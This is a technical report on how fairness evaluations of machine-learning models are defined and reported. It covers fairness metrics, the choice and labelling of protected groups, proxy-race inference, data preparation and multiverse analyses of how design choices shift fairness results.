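# Reporting standards for fairness evaluation in machine learning

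## What does a fairness result measure, and when can two results be compared?

A fairness evaluation in machine learning measures whether a model works differently for different groups of people. The model might predict who will repay a loan, which patients need extra care, or which profession a short biography describes. An evaluator groups the people in a test set by a protected attribute, such as race, sex, age or disability, and compares the model's decisions or errors across groups. Some evaluators combine two or more attributes to form intersectional groups, such as women over 60. Much of the literature calls this kind of group comparison a disaggregated evaluation.

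A system's overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy for one group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test set with 90 people from one group and 10 from another. A system that is right about all of the 90 and wrong about all of the 10 is 90% accurate overall. The paper also describes the 2018 Gender Shades study, which tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All three had a higher error rate for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall.

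A fairness result depends on many design choices, and papers often omit some of them. Two papers can name the same metric and dataset but report figures that measure different things.

### From test data to one number

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether borrowers will repay their loans. The evaluator starts with test data, which are records of past borrowers that were not used to train the model. Each record holds the features that the model uses (income, credit history), a label $Y$ that is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not, and the borrower's group $A$. From the features the model computes a score $R$, which is higher for people more likely to repay. The bank picks a decision threshold $t$ and makes a positive decision to lend, $\hat{Y} = 1$, whenever $R > t$. Raising $t$ reduces the number of loans to people who would default, but also to people who would repay.

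The evaluator then counts four kinds of outcome for each group separately. This table of counts is the group's confusion matrix.

| | Model approves | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower repaid | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Borrower defaulted | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The base metric is a performance or decision rate calculated from each group's counts. The most common choices are the true positive rate, $TP/(TP+FN)$, which is the share of good borrowers the model approves; the false positive rate, $FP/(FP+TN)$, which is the share of defaulters it approves; and the rate of positive decisions, which is $(TP+FP)$ divided by the number of people in the group.

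The meaning of "true positive rate" depends on which outcome a team codes as positive. If one team codes repayment as positive and another codes default, the second team's true positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the model correctly identifies. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), describes this reversal as a frequent source of confusion.

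The last step is aggregation, which combines the base metrics of all the groups into one number. With two groups, most people subtract one metric from the other. With more groups, there is no obvious rule. Many of the rules in use start from each group's gap, the absolute difference between its base metric and the average over groups.

The problem grows when the model chooses among many classes. In *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) use a dataset of biographies covering 28 professions and four intersectional groups. They arrange the results in a matrix with a row for each profession and a column for each group, which gives 112 rates that the evaluator must reduce to one figure. They show part of such a matrix for two models and say it is far from clear which model is fairer, and that in practice the answer depends on the evaluator's choices.

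### Three fairness conditions

Most fairness numbers measure how far a model falls short of some condition of equality between groups. Three conditions dominate. For every pair of groups $a$ and $b$:

- **Demographic parity:** $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$. All groups receive positive decisions at the same rate.
- **Equal opportunity:** $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$. All groups have the same true positive rate.
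- **Equalized odds:** $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b)$ for both $y=1$ and $y=0$. All groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as alternatives to demographic parity, to which they had two objections. First, a bank can satisfy demographic parity by approving reliable borrowers in one group and unreliable ones in another, as long as the approval rates match. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a model that predicts every outcome correctly. Equal opportunity and equalized odds always permit such a model, but they assume that the label $Y$ is correct.

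A group's base rate is the share of its members with $Y=1$. Its rate of positive decisions equals its true positive rate times its base rate, plus its false positive rate times the remaining share. If two groups have equal true and false positive rates but different base rates, their rates of positive decisions differ by $(TPR-FPR)$ times the difference in base rates. These rates can then be equal only if $TPR = FPR$, which in lending means that the model approves good borrowers at the same rate as defaulters.

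Two papers can report opposite conclusions about whether the same model is fair, without either being wrong, if one measured demographic parity and the other measured equalized odds.

A metric's name also does not always identify what was calculated. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, found 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies. The reviewers had to read the inventors' implementation of one, the "discrimination index", to learn that it compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, across groups. They advise against reporting equalized odds as a number, although it is widely used, partly because it is unclear how to combine its two rates. Equalized odds has an exact definition as a condition, but not as a single number such as 0.06.

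### The estimand

In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article in the *American Sociological Review*, urges researchers to state it precisely and independently of any statistical model before choosing how to estimate it. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that neither the data nor the algorithm determines the target, and warns of "target substitution", in which an easier quantity replaces the one that the question was about.

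The estimand of a fairness result, meaning the quantity it estimates, includes the population, the groups, the metric, the threshold and the aggregation. "Equal opportunity on a credit dataset" is too vague to identify an estimand. "The difference in true positive rate between women and men among this bank's 2025 applicants, when the bank approves every score above 0.5" comes close to a full specification.

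Two fairness results are comparable if they estimate the same quantity, or if a reader can convert one into the other.

Two fairness results can have the same value and still measure different things. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) gives an example. One researcher wants to know how much decision rates would differ between two groups if decisions followed the true outcome probabilities in the population. Another wants to know how much they differ under one particular fitted model. If both use the same fitted rule and the same sample, they get the same estimate and the same confidence interval. Readers can tell the two results apart only by the stated estimand, which is the quantity each researcher set out to estimate.

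Converting one measure to another is sometimes trivial. The false positive rate is one minus the true negative rate, so a paper that reports either has reported both. Conversion can also be impossible if a paper omits one small detail. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a system has a false negative rate of 0.01 for women and 0.1 for non-binary people, which is a difference of 0.09 and a ratio of ten to one. A reader can compute both figures from the two rates but cannot recover the ratio from the difference alone.

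A paper helps readers compare fairness results most by printing the confusion matrix for each group. Hardt and colleagues point out that their two conditions and demographic parity depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, group and outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, this takes four numbers per group. Readers can use these numbers to evaluate all three conditions under any aggregation rule, but only at the threshold used in the paper.

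Arithmetic alone cannot make results from different test data comparable, however. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that when a new version of an AI benchmark replaces an old one, someone has to supply and justify a linking function that puts both on a common scale. Similarly, fairness results from two studies of different populations cannot be compared without evidence that connects the two, even if their definitions are identical.

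### Comparable, valid, reproducible

Fairness results can be comparable and still lack validity, meaning that they don't measure the concept they are meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the social-science distinction between a construct, such as a person's risk of reoffending, and its operationalization, the quantity recorded in its place. COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so a person who commits a crime but is not arrested counts as not having reoffended.

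The best-known failure of this kind is a model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. It predicted American patients' future health needs, using the cost of their care as a stand-in for need. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so less was spent on them at the same level of illness, and the model underestimated their needs. Matos and colleagues note that its overall performance was high and that the bias went undetected until after deployment. If fifty hospitals had each reported an equal opportunity difference for such a model, with cost as the label and identical groups, threshold and aggregation, readers could have ranked the results but learned little about which patients were getting the care they needed.

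Even with good labels, a difference in true positive rates between groups may come from a poor model or from real differences between populations that the best model would show as well, and the difference alone does not show which. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined the best possible predictor under six simple accounts of how groups might differ. The structure of the data guaranteed equal true and false positive rates in only one of the six, and only if the model did not use group membership. In that case, the outcome is more common in some groups than in others, but people with the same outcome look alike whatever their group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues recommend that evaluators state their causal assumptions and add analyses that control for differences between populations.

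Measurement cannot resolve disagreements about what fairness is. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting theories of it, and they argue that disputes over fairness formulas are often about values. If one paper reports demographic parity and another reports equal opportunity, the two may be measuring different ideas of fairness. In that case, a formula for converting between the metrics would not make the results estimates of the same thing.

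Reproducibility is a separate matter. It means that somebody else can repeat an evaluation and get the same result. The newsroom ProPublica published the data, code and design choices behind its evaluation of COMPAS, and many researchers have since used them to challenge its conclusions. Repeating an evaluation helps against only some errors, however. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on the use of language models as judges, divides measurement error into random and systematic parts. A label that is wrong in the same direction every time is a systematic error, and a faithful repetition will reproduce it. If a hospital cannot release patient records, others cannot repeat its evaluation, but it may still describe its estimand exactly enough for another hospital to measure the same quantity on its own patients.

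Better reporting helps most with comparing results. It cannot fix a bad label, but readers can at least object to the label if they are told what it is.

### Four groups, one table

Consider an invented lender whose model has gone through the steps above. Among the borrowers in the test data who did repay, the model approved these numbers:

| Group | True positives | Actual positives | True positive rate |
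|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| B | 300 | 400 | 0.75 |
| C | 70 | 100 | 0.70 |
| D | 12 | 20 | 0.60 |

The model does not satisfy equal opportunity on these data, since the four rates differ. We cannot tell whether it satisfies demographic parity, because the table leaves out the people who defaulted. Researchers usually want one figure for a paper's abstract, so they need to decide how to summarize this table in a single number.

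The answer matters most when someone tries to improve the model. A mitigation method changes the data, training or outputs of a model to reduce differences between groups. Hardt and colleagues, for instance, leave the trained model unchanged and set a separate decision threshold for each group. Lowering the threshold for group D would approve more than 12 of its 20 good borrowers, and probably more defaulters too. Much fairness research consists of proposing such methods and comparing them with older ones, so a claim of progress often depends on one fairness number being smaller than another.

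Suppose a paper on a new mitigation method reports only "equal opportunity: 0.05". The reader does not know which groups the evaluators compared, what they did with people who fitted none of them, how they prepared the data, or whether they tested the model under the conditions in which people would use it. The base metric may be the true positive rate, as the name suggests, but the paper does not give the threshold or the rule for combining the groups' rates into 0.05. The authors probably trained many models and reported one, so the figure also depends on how they chose that model. Some of the 0.05 may be chance, since another training seed or another sample of borrowers might have given a different figure.

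## Which groups were compared, and who was left out?

The largest difference in true positive rates among the invented lender's four groups is 0.20, between groups A and D. An evaluator can reduce that difference without changing the model by changing which groups to compare.

| What the evaluator does | True positive rates | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all four groups | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.20 |
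| Merges C and D | 0.80, 0.75, 0.683 | 0.117 |
| Drops D | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Merges B, C and D | 0.80, 0.735 | 0.065 |
| Keeps only A and B | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.05 |

Merging groups B, C and D almost completely hides group D's rate. The combined rate is $(300+70+12)/(400+100+20) = 382/520$, or about 0.735, and 400 of the 520 people are in group B. If the model rejected every good borrower in group D, the combined rate would fall only to 0.71, and the reported difference would rise from 0.065 to 0.09.

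The choice of groups also affects claims of progress. Suppose a mitigation method gets the model to approve 16 of group D's 20 good borrowers instead of 12. The largest difference halves, from 0.20 to 0.10, for a team that keeps all four groups, but a team that drops group D sees no change.

Readers can allow for these choices only if the paper describes them. It should name the protected attributes, explain why the authors chose them, list the categories and say who assigned people to them. It should also report how many people had no label and which groups the authors merged or dropped. The paper should give group sizes separately for each outcome. Group D's true positive rate, for example, is calculated only from the 20 members who repaid, so each of them changes it by 0.05, regardless of the group's total size.

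### Who was missing from the research

Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 142 papers that used 36 tabular datasets. They compared the datasets' attributes with those that human rights charters and US and EU discrimination law protect. None of the datasets recorded religion. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but no paper used that information. A paper should therefore explain why it chose its attributes, so that readers can tell whether it left out religion, for example, because the data was missing or because the researchers thought it was irrelevant.

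Their case study on COMPAS shows that researchers usually discarded or merged small groups even when the data included them. ProPublica's dataset, which covers Broward County, Florida, has six race categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Of the 69 papers that used it, 59 gave enough information for the reviewers to reconstruct how the authors had handled race, and the reviewers found eight different approaches. In 38 papers the authors discarded some groups, in 20 they merged groups, and in one they used the full data. In 53 papers only two groups remained, most often African-American and Caucasian. Asian and Native American defendants appeared as separate groups only in the paper that used the full data.

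Those papers date from 2021 or earlier. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) reviewed 60 papers from a leading fairness conference over an overlapping period and found much the same. Twenty-four of the papers defined specific racial categories, using 14 different schemes in total. One paper presented results under three schemes without explaining why. Only three of the 24 said how they handled multiracial people: one labeled them "mixed", one put them under "other" and one excluded them. Only nine gave any reason for their categories. Across the whole sample, the reasons included the form in which the data came, methods that accept only two groups, and groups too small for stable statistics.

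The groups that matter can differ from one setting to another, so Abdu and colleagues don't conclude that everyone should use the same categories. A lender in Florida and a hospital in France have good reasons to divide people differently. Their results will be hard to compare, but readers can see why if both describe their groups.

### Has this changed?

Simson and colleagues also checked papers from two conferences in 2023 and found mostly the same datasets and protected attributes, apart from the Folktables datasets, which were new and had quickly become popular. That check did not cover how authors merged or dropped groups.

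Some more recent papers still compare only two groups. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) both limit COMPAS to African-American and Caucasian defendants, while *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025) keeps four race groups. These papers are too few to show how common each practice is now.

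Software is part of the reason evaluations reduce protected attributes to two groups. *Fairmetrics* (2025) describes an R package for measuring fairness that handles only protected attributes with two values, partly because researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate more. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) compared seven mitigation methods on 44 datasets and had to convert the data to binary form so that every method could run, a practice the same research group had criticized a year earlier. By default, their tool does this by grouping people into majority and minority.

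Papers that split people into two groups by age can define those groups differently. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan records, *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* compares people under 25 with older people, while *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* compares people aged 25 to 60 with everyone outside that range. A 65-year-old and a 20-year-old are in the same group in the second paper but not in the first, yet both papers could report "demographic parity by age on German Credit".

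The problem is worse in German Credit, which does not record borrowers' sex. In a 2024 review by Simson and colleagues, 10 of the 22 papers that used the dataset reported extracting sex from it. The closest column combines sex with marital status, and it gives single men the same code as women who are not single, according to the documentation of a corrected version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019). An evaluator who reads that code as "female" puts single men in the women's group, and the resulting "sex difference" compares two groups that each contain men and women.

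The correction has been public since 2019, but *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* and *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) still group German Credit by sex. Disclosing the groups did not prevent the mistake in any of these papers, but it let other people find it.

### Who assigned the labels?

A person's group label may come from their own answer, an official record, an annotator's judgment or a program that infers it from a name or photograph. These sources can disagree about the same person, so the same category name may cover different people in two studies.

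In one recent case, changing the method used to identify a group more than halved its size. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) tests models on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. It first assigns a judgment to the protected ethnicity group if the text contains one of 23 keywords, such as "Roma" or "Kurdish", which produces a group of 136 documents. As a check, it repeats the grouping with software that recognizes names of ethnic groups in context, and the group shrinks to 59. If a results table said only "ethnicity", a reader couldn't tell which of these groups the number described.

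Datasets often have no demographic labels. US law bans lenders from discriminating by race but also generally bars them from asking about it, except for mortgages. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) notes that France and many other European countries do not collect racial statistics. Even where companies are allowed to ask, most people might not answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey.

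Leaving out everyone without a group label is safe only if the people who answered resemble those who did not. In the lender's data, the model rejected eight good borrowers from group D. Suppose five of those eight had left the question about their group blank. Group D's true positive rate among the labeled borrowers would be 12 out of 15, or 0.80, the same as group A's. The model would look fair to group D because five of the good borrowers it rejected were missing from the calculation.

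LinkedIn's team tried to correct statistically for who had answered its survey. The adjusted estimates pointed in the right direction, but the team struggled to get their size right. After experiments that hid demographic labels from audits, Tomar (2025) proposes in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that evaluators report how many records have an unknown group and whether some groups lose labels more often than others. They should also say whether they dropped the unlabeled people, gave them a category of their own or guessed their groups.

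### Guessing race from names and addresses

The best-known way of guessing in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with how common each racial group is among people with a given surname $s$, and adjusts for where the person lives, $g$:

$$\Pr(r \mid s,g)\;\propto\;\Pr(r\mid s)\times\Pr(g\mid r)$$

Here $\Pr(r\mid s)$ is the share of people with that surname who belong to group $r$, and $\Pr(g\mid r)$ is the share of group $r$ that lives in that place. Both shares come from census data. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so BISG divides each group's product by the sum of the products for all groups to make the probabilities add up to 1. The formula assumes that surnames and locations are unrelated within a racial group, an assumption that fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau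 used this kind of inference in 2013 to look for racial disparities in car loans.

BISG produces probabilities, so the evaluator still has to decide how to use them. The simplest rule assigns each person to their most likely group. *ℓBISG* (2026) shows that with this rule, as the sample grows, the measured rate approaches the rate for people whose most likely group is $r$, which generally differs from the rate for people who are in group $r$. More data won't remove this error, because the evaluator is estimating a different quantity.

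Part of the error comes from mixing. Let $r_k$ be the true positive rate of real group $k$, and let $w_{jk}$ be the share of good borrowers labeled $j$ who actually belong to $k$. If the people with wrong labels are typical of their real groups, the measured rate for label $j$ is

$$\tilde r_j=\sum_k w_{jk}\,r_k.$$

Suppose 30% of the good borrowers labeled C really belong to A, and everyone labeled A is labeled correctly. Group C's measured rate becomes $0.7\times0.70+0.3\times0.80=0.73$, and its difference from group A falls from 0.10 to 0.07. Mislabeling like this tends to make groups look more alike.

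But the people with wrong labels are often not typical. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, studied 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when registering. They gave each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same gender and age group in the same ZIP code. Then they guessed each voter's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, and compared the results:

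| How the evaluator assigns race | Black–white difference in average monthly premium |
|---|---|
| Voters' own answers | $2.66 |
| Guessed labels, effect of mixing only | $1.71 |
| Guessed labels, actual premiums | $3.42 |

Mixing alone would have cut the difference by about a third. But with the actual premiums, the guessed labels overstated the difference, because their errors were correlated with the racial makeup and economic conditions of ZIP codes, which are also related to premiums. BISG more readily labels someone Black in a place where many Black people live, so the guessed group contains too many people from such places.

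A high overall accuracy figure can hide large errors for one group. By Xin and colleagues' counts, the method labeled 81% of all voters correctly, but it labeled as white 140,072 of the 433,825 voters who called themselves Black, almost a third. They also cite earlier mortgage studies in which guessed race exaggerated disparities and others in which it understated them, so without further evidence a reader cannot tell whether a reported disparity is too large or too small.

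Some evaluators avoid assigning people to groups. Osoba and colleagues instead count each person partly in every group, in proportion to the probabilities. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ belongs to group $j$, the estimated rate of positive decisions for that group is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_{ij}\hat Y_i}{\sum_i p_{ij}}.$$

Weighting people by their probability of belonging to a group removes the need for a cut-off probability above which someone counts as a member. This helps because *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found, on US mortgage data where location was the only clue to race, that the error in the estimated disparity was very sensitive to the exact cut-off. Weighting can still understate a disparity if race is related to the outcome in ways that names and addresses do not capture.

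Another option is to report a range. Ramineni and colleagues imagine a bank that knows its customers' savings and occupations, and a census table that shows ethnicity by occupation. Many joint distributions of savings, occupation and ethnicity fit both sources. Their method calculates the fairness metric for a large set of these distributions and reports the lowest and highest values, which shows how much the missing data matter. In 25,000 simulated cases the range always contained the true value, although each simulation had just three yes-or-no variables.

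An evaluator who guesses people's group labels should name the method and its source data, and state the cut-off or weighting rule. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes another method for inferring race, also calls for transparency about uncertainty and error rates for each group. Overall accuracy is a poor way to report these errors. The most useful way is a table comparing guessed with self-reported groups, like the one for North Carolina, from a population similar to the study's.

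### When each attribute looks fair on its own

Even with perfect labels, an evaluator who checks race and sex separately can miss a serious problem. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four equally large groups. A model makes a positive decision for every Black man and every white woman, and for nobody else.

| Rate of positive decisions | Black | White | Both races |
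|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model satisfies demographic parity by race and by sex, yet no Black woman gets a positive decision. It also satisfies equal opportunity on each attribute if half the people in each of the four race-and-sex groups have a positive label. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering and note that it can happen by accident. They found similar, less extreme violations when they applied standard methods to real data.

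A milder version appears in COMPAS. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) measured how far a model's predictions were from the truth and found that the difference between race groups was larger among men, and among women, than in the data as a whole. This can happen only if the race groups contain different proportions of men and women, because with the same proportions the overall difference would be a weighted average of the differences among men and among women.

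Mitigation methods can improve results for the attributes a paper reports while worsening them for combinations of those attributes. Tomar examined cases where a method reduced a race or sex difference by at least one percentage point. In 69.9% of them, the method also widened the difference between intersectional groups or reduced accuracy for the worst-off one. But retraining an ordinary model with a different seed produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time, so much of the apparent harm could be chance. Most of the excess over that rate came from a single method that sets separate decision thresholds for each group.

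Nobody can check every combination of attributes, since ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 intersectional groups, many of them tiny or empty. Kearns and colleagues also point out that if evaluators may define groups after seeing the errors, any imperfect model is unfair to the "group" of people it got wrong. So a paper should list the combinations it tested and say whether the authors chose them before looking at the results. It should also give the counts for each combination, because readers can't check the results for Asian women if the authors have already merged six race categories into two.

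### Small groups, privacy and statistics

There are good reasons to leave out small groups. Group D has only 20 good borrowers, so its rate of 0.60 is unreliable. Publishing detailed results for a very small group can also reveal who its members are. Osoba and colleagues list both this risk and the risk that someone will reuse the data to discriminate, and they set minimum population sizes for their measurements.

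These are reasons to withhold a number, but not to hide that a group existed. The paper can state its retention rule, which is the minimum size a group needs to be reported. New York City's rules for auditing hiring software, for example, let auditors exclude categories below 2% of the data. Tomar keeps groups with at least 25 people in the test data. That rule is clear, but it counts everyone in the group, while a true positive rate is calculated only from actual positives. If group D had 30 borrowers, of whom 20 repaid, it would pass, even though its true positive rate would depend on only 20 people. A rule for true positive rates should set a minimum number of actual positives.

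If the problem is statistical, it is usually better to report the small group's rate with its uncertainty. Simson and colleagues (2024) recommend this over discarding or merging groups. Readers can then see that the evidence on group D is weak, whereas a merged figure of 0.065 looks precise but gives almost no information about group D.

Privacy sometimes prevents authors from publishing the number of people in an excluded group. They can still publish the rule for excluding groups and say which categories it removed. However, if a paper gives the total and the counts for groups A, B and C, anyone can find group D's count by subtraction, so the authors may have to round or withhold another count as well.

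Technical privacy protections can allow authors to publish more. In LinkedIn's system, one team holds the race estimates, another holds the model's results, and the data is encrypted so that only totals can be read. The system also changes some survey answers at random. With six race categories, it keeps a true answer with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+5)$ and otherwise switches it to one of the other five. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy but more wrong labels. Authors who use such a method should report $\varepsilon$ so that readers can estimate how many labels were changed on purpose.

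## How were the data prepared, and under what conditions was the model tested?

Suppose two teams test the invented lender's model on the same four groups. The first team deletes every borrower with a missing income and tests the model on all who remain. The second fills in missing incomes with the median and tests only on borrowers who live in cities. Both could report "equal opportunity on the lender's data", even though they tested different people and gave the model different inputs.

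### What a dataset's name leaves open

A public dataset's name often covers several files. Simson and colleagues ran into this while building FairGround, the collection of 44 datasets on which they compared mitigation methods in 2025. The official source of Bank Marketing, which records a Portuguese bank's telemarketing calls, has four files:

| File | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| bank | 4,521 | 17 |
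| bank-full | 45,211 | 17 |
| bank-additional | 4,119 | 21 |
| bank-additional-full | 41,188 | 21 |

FairGround has three versions of COMPAS and four of German Credit. A paper should name the exact file and give the number of rows left after preparation, so that anyone repeating the work can notice if their data differ.

Researchers also choose the target variable, the outcome the model predicts. In Adult, a popular dataset of US census records, the usual task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) calls this threshold arbitrary and cites evidence that it greatly affects prediction accuracy for certain groups.

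Many evaluators leave the protected attribute out of the input features, but the effect is hard to predict. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of artificial datasets that resembled the Adult dataset but were built on slightly different causal assumptions. Dropping gender from the inputs reduced the difference in true positive rates by 0.13 in one dataset and increased it by 0.09 in another.

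Deleting incomplete records changes who is in the test. In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) found missing values in 2,399 of the 32,561 records in the Adult dataset. The native country was missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people. High earners made up 24% of the complete records but 14% of the incomplete ones. Filling in the missing values did not significantly change the ratio between the groups' rates of positive decisions. That might not hold for other data, so a paper should say what it did with missing values and how many records this affected.

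Routine steps such as scaling, which puts numerical features on a common range, can determine whether a model works. On a dataset of 118 firefighters seeking promotion, Schelter and colleagues found that logistic regression trained on unscaled numbers often had an accuracy below 50%. Researchers should also describe how they encoded categories as numbers and whether they grouped values such as age into bins.

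The evaluator then splits the data into a training part and a test part. If the evaluator calculates the median income before the split, information about the test borrowers leaks into the training data. Schelter and colleagues found that an earlier comparison of mitigation methods handled missing values before splitting and used the test data to choose model settings. A paper should give the order of these steps, the size of each part, the random seed, and whether the split was stratified, meaning that both parts contain the same proportions of some characteristic, such as race or the outcome.

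Finally, the evaluator picks a decision threshold. Suppose the lender raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. Group A's true positive rate falls from 0.80 to 0.55, and group C's falls from 0.70 to 0.30. The difference between them grows from 0.10 to 0.25, although the model is the same. Some organizations select a share of people instead of using a fixed score. A lender with limited funds might approve only the top 10% of applicants, so the cut-off score depends on who else applied. A paper should therefore report whether its threshold is a score or a share of people, its value, and whether it matches the rule that will apply in practice.

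### Seven versions of one dataset

In their 2024 review of data practices, Simson and colleagues tested how much differences in data preparation affect a comparison of models. Nine papers in their sample used the Bank Marketing dataset. The reviewers compared only which file each paper used, which attribute it treated as protected (age, job or marital status) and how it grouped people by that attribute. They found seven different combinations of these choices among the nine papers.

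For each combination, the reviewers trained 13 models to predict whether a customer would sign up for a term deposit. Twelve were standard configurations from an automated machine-learning tool, and the other was a logistic regression. The reviewers tested each model on 10 random splits of the data and ranked the models by F1 score and by equalized odds difference. Then they compared the rankings between combinations using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, this is

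$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

The rankings by F1 score had an average correlation of 0.747, so a model that ranked well under one combination usually ranked well under the others. The rankings by equalized odds difference had an average correlation of 0.04.

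With a correlation near zero, choosing the fairest model under one combination is about as good as choosing at random for another. If two rankings of 13 models are unrelated, the model ranked first in one has a one in 13 chance of ranking first in the other, and on average it ranks seventh. In one run, the second-fairest model under one combination was the second-least fair under another. The team repeated the comparison with mitigation methods, and those rankings were also unstable.

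Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because combinations with different protected attributes measure different things. A model that treats age groups alike may not treat married and single customers alike. But a reader who knows only that two papers used the Bank Marketing dataset cannot tell whether their rankings should agree.

Chance probably contributes to the instability as well. Rankings by demographic parity were more stable, which the reviewers attributed to true positive rates being calculated from fewer people. Comparing rankings from different splits under the same combination would show how much of the instability is due to chance.

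### 61,440 models, each tested in 28 ways

The Bank Marketing study covers only choices that researchers happened to make. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson and colleagues examined how much such choices could change a result. They used multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers list the choices in an analysis and run it with every combination of options.

Their models predicted whether Americans under 65 with low incomes had public health insurance, and race was the protected attribute. The team varied nine choices in building the models:

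| Choice | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Whether race and sex are input features | 4 |
| Which race groups to drop from the training data | 5 |
| Whether to scale numbers | 2 |
| How to bin age | 4 |
| How to bin income | 4 |
| How to encode ordered categories | 2 |
| Type of model | 4 |
| How to stratify the split | 4 |
| Decision threshold | 3 |

Multiplying the options gives 61,440 combinations. The team then evaluated each model in 28 ways without changing its predictions. They compared either nine race groups or two, white people and everyone else, and kept or dropped the race groups that the model's training data had left out. They used either the full test data or one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles or people who had not served in the military.

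The fairness metric was again called equalized odds difference. Here it meant the largest difference between any two groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate. The formula printed under the same name in the Bank Marketing study uses only true positive rates, which makes it an equal opportunity difference.

With the evaluation held fixed, the metric covered its entire possible range, from 0 to 1, across the 61,440 models. Its correlation with F1 score was weak (0.149). The evaluation choices mattered just as much, alone moving the metric by at least 0.9 for 94.51% of the models. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 when the team compared all nine groups on the full test data, and a perfect 0 under another evaluation.

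### Which choices mattered most?

To find out which of the nine design choices drove the differences between models, the team divided up the variance of the fairness metric:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \cdots$$

Here $V_i$ is the variance from choice $i$ alone, averaging over all the other choices. $V_{ij}$ is the extra variance that appears because the effect of choice $i$ depends on choice $j$, which is called an interaction. Further terms cover interactions of three or more choices. Nine choices give $2^9-1=511$ terms in total.

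An invented example with two choices shows how this works. The cells give the fairness metric, where lower is fairer:

| | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold at 10% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split stratified by outcome | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Split not stratified | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

The total variance is 0.0475. The row averages lie 0.15 above and below the overall average, so stratification alone contributes $0.15^2=0.0225$, or 47%. The column averages differ much less, so the threshold alone contributes only 5%. The remaining 47% comes from the interaction between the two, because the 10% threshold makes results much worse in the first row and better in the second. Someone who looked only at the column averages would conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

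The real results had a similar pattern. Stratification of the split accounted for 37.5% of the variance, its interaction with the threshold for 31.3%, and the threshold alone for 8.1%. None of the other 508 terms exceeded 0.8%. The 10% threshold produced the least fair models when the split was stratified by outcome, but the fairest on average under every other kind of split.

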